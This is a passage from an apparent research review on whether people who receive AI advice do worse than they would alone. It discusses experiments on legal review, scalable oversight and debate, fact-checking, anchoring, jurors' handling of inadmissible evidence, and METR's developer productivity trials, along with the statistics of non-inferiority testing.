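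This is less clear for newer systems. *AutoAnalysis*, a later synthesis by the same three researchers, covers 420 peer-reviewed papers on generative AI. People with AI beat people alone by a wide margin where the AI alone was stronger, but not where people alone were stronger. Fewer than one in ten of the comparisons include a score for the AI alone, so for the rest nobody can tell how much participants would have gained by copying the AI's answers. The synthesis also counts faster work as better performance, so some of the gains are in speed rather than accuracy. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

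Most experiments also give people little chance to learn when to rely on the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 questions, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave participants that feedback. When the AI explained its answers, people working with it did 0.30 standard deviations better than the better of the person or the AI alone if they got feedback, and 0.31 worse if they didn't.

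The favourable figure rests on 24 comparisons, and its credible interval includes zero. No study varied the feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the contrast. The figure also compares assisted people with the better of the person and the AI alone, so it doesn't directly show that feedback keeps people from doing worse than they would unaided. But people who never find out which answers were right have little way to learn when to override the AI, and experienced users may not behave like participants in a single session.

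### Reviewing default judgments

When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, a court can enter a default judgment for the plaintiff. Nobody contests the plaintiff's papers, so the court has to check them. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County spend about four minutes on each debt-collection case, with files that average about 55 pages. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built an assistant that assesses whether a case meets each legal requirement and quotes the passages that support each verdict (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026).

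Sixty-six law students received the same 80-minute training and were randomly assigned to review cases with or without the assistant. The two groups worked in separate rooms from the same checklist of seven requirements, with up to ten minutes per case. Averaged across the requirements, assisted students were right about 94% of the time and unaided students about 88%, a difference of 5.3 points. Assisted students also spent 12.8 seconds (about a quarter) less on each requirement, so extra time can't explain their higher accuracy. Few experiments test so directly whether being free to ignore AI advice keeps people from doing worse than they would alone, and this result clearly supports the view that it does.

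Students could have made most of that gain by accepting every verdict from the assistant. The assistant alone averaged about 93% and was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements, so copying it would have added a little over four points. Assisted students rejected most of its wrong verdicts, and on six of the seven requirements they were slightly more accurate than the assistant, though Worledge and colleagues did not find this difference statistically significant. They also accepted some wrong verdicts in cases that unaided students got right, but those losses were smaller than the gains from accepting correct ones.

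The quoted passages may have helped. Checking a quotation takes less time than searching 55 pages for it, and the students saved the most time on requirements that involved such searches. But no group saw verdicts without quotations, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the quotations.

The average also doesn't show changes in the kind of error. On the requirement that the plaintiff not request more than the original complaint did, accuracy was 90% without assistance and 91% with it. But assisted students caught 17 of the 18 defects, compared with 11 for unaided students, and wrongly rejected slightly more sound cases. On the debtor's address, accuracy rose by seven points with assistance, although the number of defects caught fell from 13 to 12 out of 19. That one-case difference could easily be chance.

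Working alone, the students rejected 8 of 11 cases with defects serious enough to rule out a judgment, while the court had rejected none of the 6 such cases in a sample of 92 requests, so the students' unaided results do not represent the court's. The students had more time and an explicit checklist, but they were new to the work. Court staff, who have four minutes per case, might gain more from the assistant, or they might start accepting its verdicts without reading the quotations. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court.

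### An early success for oversight, and a second look

Law students can check a verdict against the file, but amplified oversight is meant for cases that are harder to check. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) reported an encouraging early result in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They let people question one of Anthropic's chatbots before answering multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection drawn largely from high-school, university and professional exams. Others came from QuALITY and concerned stories of about 5,000 words, which people could not finish reading within the five-minute limit.

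| Questions | People alone | Model asked directly | Model with the best prompting tried | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exams | 57.2% | 57.2% | 65.6% | 75.4% |
| Stories | 48.6% | 59.2% | 66.9% | 76.8% |

With the model's help, people gained 18 points on the exams and 28 on the stories, and scored higher than the model on both. But only ten people took part, five on each task, and Bowman and colleagues excluded the best unaided performer on each task from the results. These two had scored 84% and 89% alone, better than the model, whereas the experiment was about people who do worse than it. Even if they had gained nothing from the model, including them would have left average gains of about 15 and 23 points, so the exclusion doesn't explain the result. But it removes the people who had the most to lose by following the model's advice.

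The comparison was not randomised either. Everyone answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it, so practice could have raised the unaided scores. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which would not be possible for people overseeing an AI on questions nobody has settled. The exam questions had no time limit, so on those the experiment didn't control for how long people spent with and without the model.

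Bowman and colleagues thought that participants had succeeded partly by cross-examining the model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts and came to doubt this. On the exam questions, participants who ended up right had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. Participants did best when they hadn't consulted the model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many answered the questions they knew and took the model's answer on the rest.

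By a rough calculation, a participant who followed this rule and took the model's answer only when she didn't know the answer herself would score about 75.6%, close to the 75.4% that participants actually scored. The calculation assumes that when working alone, she guesses among four options whenever she doesn't know the answer, so to score 57.2% she must know about 43% of the answers. It also assumes that the model is right on 57.2% of the other 57% of questions.

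The close match is partly luck, since the model may do worse on questions that people find hard, and skilful questioning may improve its answers. Still, the calculation shows that people could gain this much without any skill at judging the model's arguments. The message counts are weaker evidence, because a hard question can cause both a longer conversation and a wrong answer. Recchia and colleagues found no such relationship on the story questions, where participants could hardly have known the answers beforehand.

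Someone who follows this rule does no worse than she would alone, as long as she can tell what she knows from what she doesn't. But the rule is of little use for overseeing a stronger model. Once the model knows everything she knows, her own answers add nothing, and she copies the model's answers to every other question.

Recchia and colleagues therefore ran new experiments on subjects that few participants would know: law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the paper, describes the first experiment, in which 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, then questioned GPT-3.5 and could change their answers. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model's direct answers were right 75% of the time. Each participant had one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong. On that question,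 72 participants (37.5%) finished with the right answer, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

For the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, all participants saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it 74%, not a significant difference. In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Some said they had found nothing to contradict the answer and had taken this as support for it.

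Neither experiment had an unaided group that worked for the same length of time. The first compared people's initial guesses with the answers they gave after several minutes of work with the model, and the second compared two kinds of assistance. People who researched for 20 minutes without GPT-4's answer might have scored well below or well above 74%. The results are useful evidence about how people check an AI's work, but neither experiment tested whether being free to ignore AI advice keeps people from doing worse than they would alone.

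### What a fair test needs

In a fair test, the assisted and unaided groups have the same time, stakes and ordinary tools, such as web search. Researchers should assign people to the groups at random, because those who choose to use AI may differ in skill or motivation from those who don't. The answers people give before seeing the advice are a poor substitute for an unaided group's answers, because people have spent less time on them than on their assisted answers.

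Even a well-designed experiment can leave the question open if the researchers use the wrong statistical test. An ordinary significance test checks whether the data are hard to reconcile with the assumption that two groups perform equally well. If the data are compatible with that assumption, the researchers report no significant difference, and readers may conclude that the assistance did no harm.

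But a small experiment can miss a large drop in accuracy. Suppose 200 people each answer one question with AI and 75% of them are right, while 80% of another 200 are right without it. The five-point difference is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.23), and its 95% confidence interval runs from 13 points worse with AI to 3 points better.

A non-inferiority test is a statistical test of whether one condition is worse than another by less than a margin fixed in advance. Researchers set the margin at a loss they would tolerate, say two percentage points. They start by assuming that assistance lowers accuracy by at least that much, and reject this assumption only if the evidence against it is strong enough. In a one-sided 5% test, assistance passes if the lower end of the 90% confidence interval for the change in accuracy is above minus two points.

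For accuracy, the number of judgements needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d².

p₁ and p₂ are the unaided and assisted accuracies, and d is the margin. The value 1.645 comes from the 5% limit on the chance of passing assistance that lowers accuracy by two percentage points. The value 1.282 gives the test 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of passing assistance that makes no difference. If both accuracies are 80% and the margin is two points, each group needs 8.564 × 0.32 / 0.0004, or about 6,850, judgements.

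The requirement depends heavily on the margin, because halving the margin quadruples the number.

| Margin | Judgements needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 270 |
| 5 points | 1,100 |
| 2 points | 6,850 |
| 1 point | 27,400 |

Researchers need fewer judgements if assistance helps. If it raises accuracy from 80% to 82%, about 1,650 judgements per group can rule out a two-point loss with the same power. An experiment with a clear gain, like the one with the law students, can therefore support the guarantee on average accuracy without a very large sample. Researchers need the larger samples when assistance makes little difference, which is also when people are most tempted to read "no significant difference" as "no worse".

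The formula also assumes independent judgements. If each rater answers 50 questions, a careless rater affects 50 results. With a correlation of 0.05 between answers from the same rater, the required number of judgements rises by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45. The two-point test would then need about 23,600 judgements in each group, from more than 470 raters.

Recchia and colleagues' main experiment shows how the two kinds of test can differ. They recruited enough people for a 90% chance of detecting a difference of about eight points. Their published averages and standard deviations, with about 53 people in each group, are consistent with the research questions having lowered accuracy by as much as two and a half to three points. The difference was not significant, but the result would also have failed a non-inferiority test with a two-point margin. Worledge and colleagues describe an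 earlier experiment with 206 law students in which AI highlighting cut the time taken by 30% without a measured drop in quality, which is weaker than showing that quality did not drop.

Worledge and colleagues used a related test to check whether the assistant's own accuracy stayed within two points, in either direction, when they changed defendants' names to suggest a different race or gender. A sample of 155 cases was enough because they could run each case through the assistant under several names and its accuracy hardly changed. Researchers can't do quite the same with people, since someone who has already judged a case can't come to it fresh.

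The guarantee is even harder to test on rare, serious errors. In the law students' experiment, only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group involved a defect that should have ruled out a judgment. Assisted students caught nine of their 11, and unaided students caught eight. At that frequency, testing for a difference of two percentage points in how often the groups catch serious defects would take more than 100,000 reviews in each group. Including more defective cases would reduce that number, but reviewers who keep finding defects may start to look harder for them.

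## When advice, once seen, cannot be set aside

An ideal decision-maker ignores advice by giving the answer she would have given without it. Blackwell's argument rests on the assumption that she can still do this after seeing the advice. But a rater who reads the AI's verdict before she starts searching never forms an answer without it. Even if she is free to ignore the verdict, she has to work out what she would have concluded if she hadn't read it, and by then it may have influenced which pages she opened and how carefully she read them.

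Bad advice can influence people because they wrongly trust the adviser, and better information might correct that. People can also be influenced by advice they know is worthless, in which case information about the adviser won't help. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to give people advice and tell them it is useless.

### Advice that people know is useless

*On the inability to ignore useless advice* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2017) reports four experiments in which participants estimated quantities and received advice that the researchers had introduced as useless. Participants still moved their estimates towards it. The shift remained after the researchers accounted for any intentional use of the advice, so it was at least partly unintended.

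Schultze and colleagues attribute the shift to anchoring, in which a value or answer someone has already seen pulls their later judgement towards it, even when they know it is uninformative. The traditional explanation is that people start from that value and adjust away from it, but stop too soon. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, by Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, found no evidence for such adjustment. Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, suggest instead that an anchor brings to mind what it shares with the thing being judged and makes the differences harder to think of. A rater who has just read that a bridge opened in 1932 would more easily think of reasons it looks like a 1930s bridge. If anchoring works this way, warning her afterwards to disregard the date comes too late, because the date has already affected which reasons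 occur to her.

A pull towards advice does not always make estimates worse. Suppose a person moves her estimate a fraction w of the way towards the advice. Let s be the typical size of her own errors and r that of the adviser's (in both cases, the square root of the average squared error). If her errors average out to zero and are unrelated to the adviser's, her average squared error after the move is

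(1 − w)² s² + w² r².

This is smaller than s², her average squared error without advice, as long as w is below 2s²/(s² + r²), which is twice the ideal weight. If her typical error is 10 and the adviser's is 30, any move of less than 20% toward the advice makes her more accurate on average, and a 10% move reduces her typical error to 9.5. If the adviser's typical error is 100, any move of more than about 2% makes her less accurate on average, and a 10% move raises her typical error to 13.5.

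An ideal decision-maker would move less toward worse advice, but Schultze and colleagues found that the part of the shift caused by anchoring did not depend on how good the advice was. They call this a potential threat to accuracy, which is a fair description because the same shift does little harm when the advice is mediocre but a lot when it is terrible.

Collins, in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, objects to treating anchoring as a bias at all. Someone pricing a four-bedroom house can sensibly start from the sale price of the three-bedroom house next door and add something for the extra room. Similarly, a person who moves towards an AI's answer may be using it as evidence. This is a good reason not to count every case of following AI advice as anchoring, but it has less force against the experiments on useless advice, where participants had been told that the advice gave them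 no evidence.

### Evidence that a court has excluded

Courts have long relied on people's ability to disregard what they know. When jurors hear inadmissible evidence, the judge tells them to ignore it, and the law generally presumes that they do.

*Inadmissible evidence and juror verdicts* describes an experiment in which 288 mock jurors watched a videotape of a realistic simulated trial. One version contained inadmissible evidence that supported conviction, another contained inadmissible evidence that supported acquittal, and a third contained none. The judge's instructions stressed either the defendant's right to due process or the importance of an accurate verdict. Each juror gave a verdict alone, then gave another after deliberating in a group.

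The jurors who saw no inadmissible evidence were the baseline. If the others had set the evidence aside, they would have convicted at the same rate. Those who saw the evidence for acquittal convicted less often. Those who saw the evidence for conviction did not differ significantly from the baseline, and it made no difference which instructions the judge gave. If the groups were equal in size, about 96 people saw each version, and an experiment that small would usually miss a difference of ten percentage points in conviction rates. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that jurors can ignore evidence against a defendant.

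A meta-analysis, *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, gives a more reliable answer by pooling 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence moved verdicts toward the side it favoured, and telling jurors to ignore it did not remove the effect. *Brain Lessons Limiting Instructions* (2025) quotes the meta-analysis as describing the remaining effect as small but "quite robust", whichever side the evidence favoured. Jurors may comply better when the judge explains why the evidence was excluded.

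Whether people can disregard information also seems to depend on why they should. *Effective?* (2019), a blog post about juries, quotes a 1997 study that found jurors disregarded evidence excluded because it was not credible, but not evidence excluded on a legal technicality. This limits what the research on juries can show about AI advice. An illegally recorded confession may well be true, and a juror who breaks the rule and uses it may reach a more accurate verdict. A rater who ignores an AI's verdict does so because it might be wrong, which is closer to the case of evidence that was not credible, which jurors did disregard.

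Professional training does not seem to solve the problem. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) reports experiments with serving judges. Their decisions were affected by demands made in settlement talks, a conversation protected by attorney-client privilege, an alleged rape victim's sexual history, a plaintiff's criminal record and information the government had promised not to use at sentencing. This happened even when the judges themselves had ruled the information inadmissible.

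But the judges did manage to ignore evidence obtained by violating a defendant's right to counsel. They also ignored the outcome of a search when deciding whether the police had had good enough grounds for it. Wistrich and colleagues call this success surprising, and it counts against any claim that people can never disregard what they know. It also means that we can't assume people will or won't be able to ignore one kind of information based on how they handle another.

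Trying harder to ignore something can also lead people to overcorrect. *Can jurors disregard inadmissible evidence* reports trials of a package of four interventions designed to help mock jurors disregard such evidence. Those who received the package convicted less often than the comparison groups, including one that had never seen the inadmissible evidence. The researchers regard this as promising, but jurors who convict less often than people who never saw the evidence have not returned to the verdicts they would have reached without it.

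### Ten ways to show a fact-check

The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether raters could set aside an AI's verdict in realistic work. Its main experiment had ten groups of about 72 online raters, each in a different condition. One group worked without assistance. Eight saw different parts of the AI's output, such as its web searches, the quotations it selected as evidence, its reasoning about each claim, its verdicts and its confidence. The last group saw a debate, with a written case for the sentence being accurate and another for it being inaccurate.

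In the tutorial, the researchers told raters that the assistant was still learning and could make mistakes, and to use its information only as far as they thought it valid. They also put a caution at the top of each fact-check that it could be misleading, and a separate warning on each verdict. Every assisted group got these warnings, so we can't tell from the experiment how much they helped, only how raters did with them in place.

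The main results concern the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. To measure confidence, Jain and colleagues ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and calculated the share of usable runs that agreed with the majority verdict. For these 280 sentences, that share was at most 62%, and the AI was right only 60.5% of the time.

| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Accuracy overall |
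|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Searches and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. Jain and colleagues also give the overall unaided accuracy as 69.3% on one of their charts, but only 67.3% fits the two figures beside it in the table, so the gain from showing evidence alone was probably six points, not four. Showing evidence alone was the only form of assistance that produced a statistically significant gain overall.

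Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did much better than unaided raters where the AI was right and much worse where it was wrong. Per hundred sentences, they gained about 8.9 right answers and lost about 6.5, so on these figures they did slightly better overall than unaided raters. They would have done worse overall if the AI had been right on less than about 53% of the sentences, assuming the same average gain on each sentence it got right and the same average loss on each it got wrong.

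Raters who saw only searches and evidence were more accurate where the AI was right and no less accurate where it was wrong. A quotation from a web page can still be useful when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The display also didn't offer a conclusion, so raters had to reach their own. Where the AI was wrong, showing its verdict without reasoning or confidence did not significantly lower accuracy, but showing it with either one did. This suggests that raters found a wrong verdict harder to set aside when the AI argued for it or said how sure it was.

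All forms of assistance, including the evidence display, made raters slower. Raters therefore took more time to achieve the six-point gain, so it doesn't strictly meet the guarantee.

Jain and colleagues also tested whether money would make raters more careful. They offered a bonus equal to raters' hourly pay for getting at least 80% of answers right. On the sentences that the AI got wrong, unaided raters scored 67.1% when offered the bonus and 61.4% without it. Raters who were offered the same bonus but saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were still significantly less accurate on those sentences than the unaided raters. The bonus seems to have improved people's own checking without helping them resist a wrong verdict, although the researchers ran the assisted bonus conditions a week after the unaided one.

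### Practised raters and routing

In a later wave of experiments, the raters had more practice, and unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen to 74.1%. Showing evidence alone no longer made a significant difference. Raters who saw everything, including verdicts and confidence, scored 70.0%, significantly below the unaided baseline, even though they had been warned about the display and were free to ignore it.

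This is one of the most direct failures of the guarantee in these experiments. However, the same people could take part in more than one condition, so the groups were less cleanly separated than in the earlier wave. The harm was also confined to the sentences on which the AI was weak. Over all 1,918 sentences, most of which the AI judged with high confidence, assisted raters still did better than unaided ones.

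Routing means deciding case by case, usually by the AI's confidence, whether the AI or a person gives the answer. Jain and colleagues let the AI judge every sentence on which its confidence was above 62% and gave the other 280 to people, combining several raters' answers by majority vote. Routing with unaided raters raised accuracy over all sentences from the AI's 87.7% to 89.3%, because the raters' majority was right on 71.3% of the 280 sentences, well above the AI's accuracy on them. When the raters could see the AI's evidence, accuracy over all sentences was 91.3%.

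Practice could explain most of the last two points of that improvement, because the unaided raters came from the first round, while the evidence-assisted raters came from a later round open to everyone who had taken part before. In the final wave, when both groups had practised raters, routing reached 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with evidence. With the full display, including confidence, it reached only 88.9%, so a laboratory that routed hard cases to experienced people and then showed them everything the AI had produced would have lost part of the gain from routing.

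Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure its success, which tends to inflate the result. They acknowledge this. A range of nearby thresholds also beat the AI alone, so the advantage doesn't depend on that exact value.

### Advisers who argue for an answer

When the AI's verdict was wrong, raters who saw its reasoning read an argument for a false conclusion. Oversight researchers study this situation deliberately. In consultancy, one adviser argues for an answer, which may be wrong, and a judge decides whether to accept it. In debate, two advisers argue for opposing answers and the judge chooses between them. Researchers hope that each adviser will expose the other's errors.

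In Jain and colleagues' debate condition, raters who saw the two opposing write-ups scored 64.9% on the 280 sentences, not significantly different from the 67.3% scored by unaided raters. Their scores were also close to those of unaided raters both when the AI's own verdict was right and when it was wrong. Adding the opposing case seems to have removed both the harm and the benefit of showing the AI's argument alone.

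The raters may have stopped reading the debates. The debate display contained twice as much text as the next longest, and nobody had trained the model to argue for both sides. If the raters ignored the debates, they did what the guarantee depends on people being able to do, but the debates were useless to them. The result also doesn't show that debate was harmless, because the published standard error is compatible with raters doing anywhere from about nine points worse than they would alone to three points better.

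Jain and colleagues summarise earlier experiments on debate, which had mixed results. Debate helped when the advisers knew something that the judge did not, for instance because only they could read the text in question. When judges had the same information as the advisers, they gained little, and further rounds of argument did not add to the gain. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that two-turn debate did not help human judges answer hard reading comprehension questions.

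These two kinds of experiment test different things. Without help, a judge who cannot read the text will do little better than guessing, so she has few right answers to lose. A gain in that setting shows that arguments can convey information to her, but it is weak evidence of whether she could keep a sound judgement of her own when a persuasive adviser disagrees. Testing that requires a judge with her own access to the evidence, such as the web search Jain and colleagues' raters had, and a comparison group that works from that evidence alone.

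Comparing debate with consultancy can't show whether being free to ignore advice keeps judges from doing worse than they would alone, because both groups of judges have help. Judges could do much better with debate than with consultancy and still do worse than they would with neither. Experiments that use language models as judges, such as those in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024), can show whether a weaker model extracts the truth from a stronger one's arguments, but not whether a person can disregard an argument once she has read it.

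### An adviser that is almost always wrong

Jain and colleagues' assistant was right more often than not, even on its worst sentences. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied what people do when following the AI is almost always a mistake. They asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The answers are hard to find in online text, and the language model the study used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always answered incorrectly. Participants could always decline to answer.

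The researchers ran five experiments with 3,132 participants in total, randomly assigning each participant to have access to the AI or not. In the first four experiments, participants with access chose whether to consult the AI on each question, so they could ignore its answer or never see it. In the fifth, called Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically. Studies 2 to 4 also varied whether accuracy affected pay. Some participants earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

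| Experiment | Paid for accuracy? | Right without AI | Right with AI | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, advice on request | No | 28% | 10% | 17% | 1% |
| | Yes | 33% | 17% | 21% | 2% |
| Study 3, advice on request | No | 28% | 11% | 32% | 2% |
| | Yes | 27% | 16% | 41% | 8% |
| Study 4, advice shown automatically | No | 27% | 7% | 35% | 1% |
| | Yes | 27% | 14% | 39% | 7% |

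In every row, people with access to the AI gave far fewer right answers than people without it. Pooling the unpaid groups, Marcoccia and colleagues report 27.5% right without the AI and 9.2% with it, a net loss of about two thirds of the right answers people would have given alone. The loss was similar whether or not people had asked for the advice, so letting them choose when to consult the AI gave them little protection. Unpaid people who could choose consulted it on more than five of the six questions.

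People with the AI also almost stopped declining to answer, which matters wherever a wrong answer is worse than none. Under the payment rule in Study 3, someone who declined all six questions would have lost nothing. People without the AI would have lost about 3 cents on average, and people with it about 36 cents.

The experiment was designed to produce losses. The AI was nearly always wrong, so people had almost no chance to gain from it, and anyone who followed it on a question they could have answered alone scored below their baseline. The size of the drop is not evidence of how people fare with AI systems in general. GPT-5.5 and other models that Marcoccia and colleagues checked were often right on the same questions, although all of them failed on the hardest one. People who deferred as readily to one of those models might well have done better than the unaided group.

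The drop also doesn't prove that people were unable to set the advice aside. In the Study 2 groups that were not paid for accuracy, participants' average confidence rating was 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it. People that confident presumably believed the AI, so mistaken trust alone can explain the results. The experiments on useless advice are better evidence that people can't ignore advice, because participants had been told what the advice was worth, though the losses those experiments imply may be smaller.

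Mistaken trust can be hard to correct even with experience. A post by the psychology society SPSP describes an experiment in which people predicted the price of a fictitious stock with help from several financial advisers, some of whom did reliably worse than chance. Participants met each adviser many times and still followed the advice more than the advisers' records justified. The researchers attributed this partly to optimistic initial expectations and partly to participants interpreting later results in ways that confirmed them.

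Payment for accuracy reduced the harm in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments. Paid participants asked for advice less often (4.5 times out of six in Study 3, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants) and gave more right answers with the AI than unpaid participants did. But they still gave 40% to 50% fewer right answers than paid participants working alone. The researchers conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgement, not their ability. The improvement partly supports this, since people who ignore advice when paid for accuracy must be able to ignore it. However, the payments were small, and most of the loss remained. Larger payments might have reduced it further, or shown that the rest came from beliefs that money doesn't change.

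## Attention, effort and time spent on the advice

Reading advice takes time, so it can make a person less accurate even if she then ignores it. Suppose a rater has ten minutes per sentence. Working alone, she is right 80% of the time after ten minutes and 76% of the time after eight. The AI's verdict and reasoning take two minutes to read. If she reads them, finds them unconvincing and gives them no weight, she has only eight minutes left for her own research. Her accuracy is then 76%, when it would have been 80% if she had not read the advice at all.

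She therefore has to decide whether the advice is worth reading before she knows what is in it. After eight minutes of her own research, she still makes 24 mistakes per hundred sentences. To be worth the time it takes, the advice has to reduce that number by at least four (a sixth), counting any new mistakes it causes.

More generally, if A(t) is her accuracy after t minutes alone, T is the time she has and r is the time the advice takes to read, the price of reading it is

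A(T) − A(T − r).

A clerk loses almost nothing by spending time on the advice if her last few minutes of searching rarely turn up anything new, but she loses a lot if she is rushed. If she has four minutes per file and spends two of them on the advice, she gives up half of her own search.

Even when reading advice takes time and effort, an ideal decision-maker can expect to do no worse than she would alone, because she reads it only when she expects the benefit to outweigh the time and effort. But she must be able to skip the advice and have a fair idea of how much it usually helps.

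### Developers who were free not to use AI

Software developers misjudged how AI affected the time their work took in a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and for nearly every task a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they could choose any tool, or none if they expected it not to help.

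Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. At that rate, a developer finishes about 16% fewer tasks in the same working time. The extra time does not seem to have improved the work. Other developers typically reviewed the code before it went into a project, and Becker and colleagues found its quality similar in both conditions.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. They therefore had no reason to stop using it, and screen recordings show that they used it on about five in six of the tasks where it was allowed.

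In the recordings, developers who were allowed to use AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. On a task that takes 119 minutes with AI instead of 100 without it, that is about 15 minutes, not counting time spent writing prompts. They spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, but evidently didn't save enough to make up for the added work. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they often spent time reading suggestions they then ignored.

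A different explanation is that the developers used AI because it made the work easier, even if it was slower. Some said that using AI took less effort, and they were paid $150 an hour, so working slowly didn't reduce their pay. But the developers also reported that AI had made them faster, and people who knowingly choose a slower method don't usually report that.

The trial is small, and the tools are now old (mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet). Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to unfamiliar or smaller projects, where a developer's knowledge gives less advantage over the AI.

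METR (2026) has since published results from a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from the first trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new recruits | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one participant completed none of the tasks assigned by coin flip to the no-AI condition. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. Other developers found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while an AI agent ran.

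The missing tasks are probably the ones where AI helps most, so METR thinks the figures understate the benefit. The first trial had some of this problem too. In the post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The 19% slowdown was therefore measured on tasks that people were still willing to do alone.

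At face value, the second experiment's results would fail a non-inferiority test with a 5% margin for both groups, since both intervals include a 9% slowdown. The selection of tasks makes a slowdown that large less likely than the intervals suggest. The guarantee did fail for the developers and tools in the first trial, but that trial is poor evidence that developers in late 2026 are slower with AI than without it.

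### Accepting a less accurate answer to save effort

The developers were wrong about how AI affected their work, but even someone with perfectly accurate beliefs can do worse with advice if she would rather avoid the effort of checking it. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) models a person who sees an AI's recommendation and its confidence, then either accepts the recommendation or solves the task herself.

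A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one costs β. Solving the task costs her a further λ in time or effort, and accepting costs nothing. If she is right with probability a when she solves it, and the AI is right with probability h, her expected payoffs are

accept: h − (1 − h)β

solve: a − (1 − a)β − λ.

She accepts whenever h is at least a − λ/(1 + β).

Suppose a person is right 99% of the time alone, the AI is right 98% of the time, and a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, so β is 1. Accepting the AI's answer is then worth 0.96 on average, and solving the case herself is worth 0.98 − λ, where λ is the effort of solving as a fraction of the value of a right answer. She accepts once λ reaches 0.02. If λ is 0.1, she gains 0.08 on each case she accepts, but over 10,000 such cases the expected number of errors rises from 100 to 200.

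Bansal and colleagues count her effort as part of the team's payoff, so the team has gained by their measure, but a hospital or an AI laboratory that cares only about errors is worse off. If her effort subtracts 0.1 from the payoff, the employer would have to penalise a wrong answer more than nine times as much as it rewards a right one to make her solve the tasks herself. An employer can also encourage her to accept the AI's advice by penalising people who override it.

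The model also implies that the AI's accuracy matters only when the person accepts its answer. Bansal and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to maximise the team's expected payoff, which sometimes made them less accurate. The expected payoff usually rose, but the actual payoff, calculated from whether the answers were right, often fell, so the method isn't yet a reliable remedy.

People can also hand a task to the AI and then check the result. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who chooses how often to delegate and how hard to check, and who redoes the task herself when she spots an error. Like free information, the AI only adds to her options, so her own payoff never falls. Her employer's payoff can fall, because the employer loses more than she does from an error and gains less from the effort she saves.

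In one of their examples, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The table applies their formulas to a worker for whom doing the task costs 2 units.

| What the worker does | Accuracy | Her payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task herself | 75% | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| Delegates without checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates and checks, if she is good at spotting errors | 80% | 4.1 | 8.6 |

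A worker who is good at spotting the AI's errors chooses to check, and everyone gains. A worker who is bad at it would get too little from checking to justify the effort, so she delegates without checking, and accuracy drops by ten points even though she doesn't overrate the AI. To match her unaided accuracy, she would have to catch about 38% of the AI's errors.

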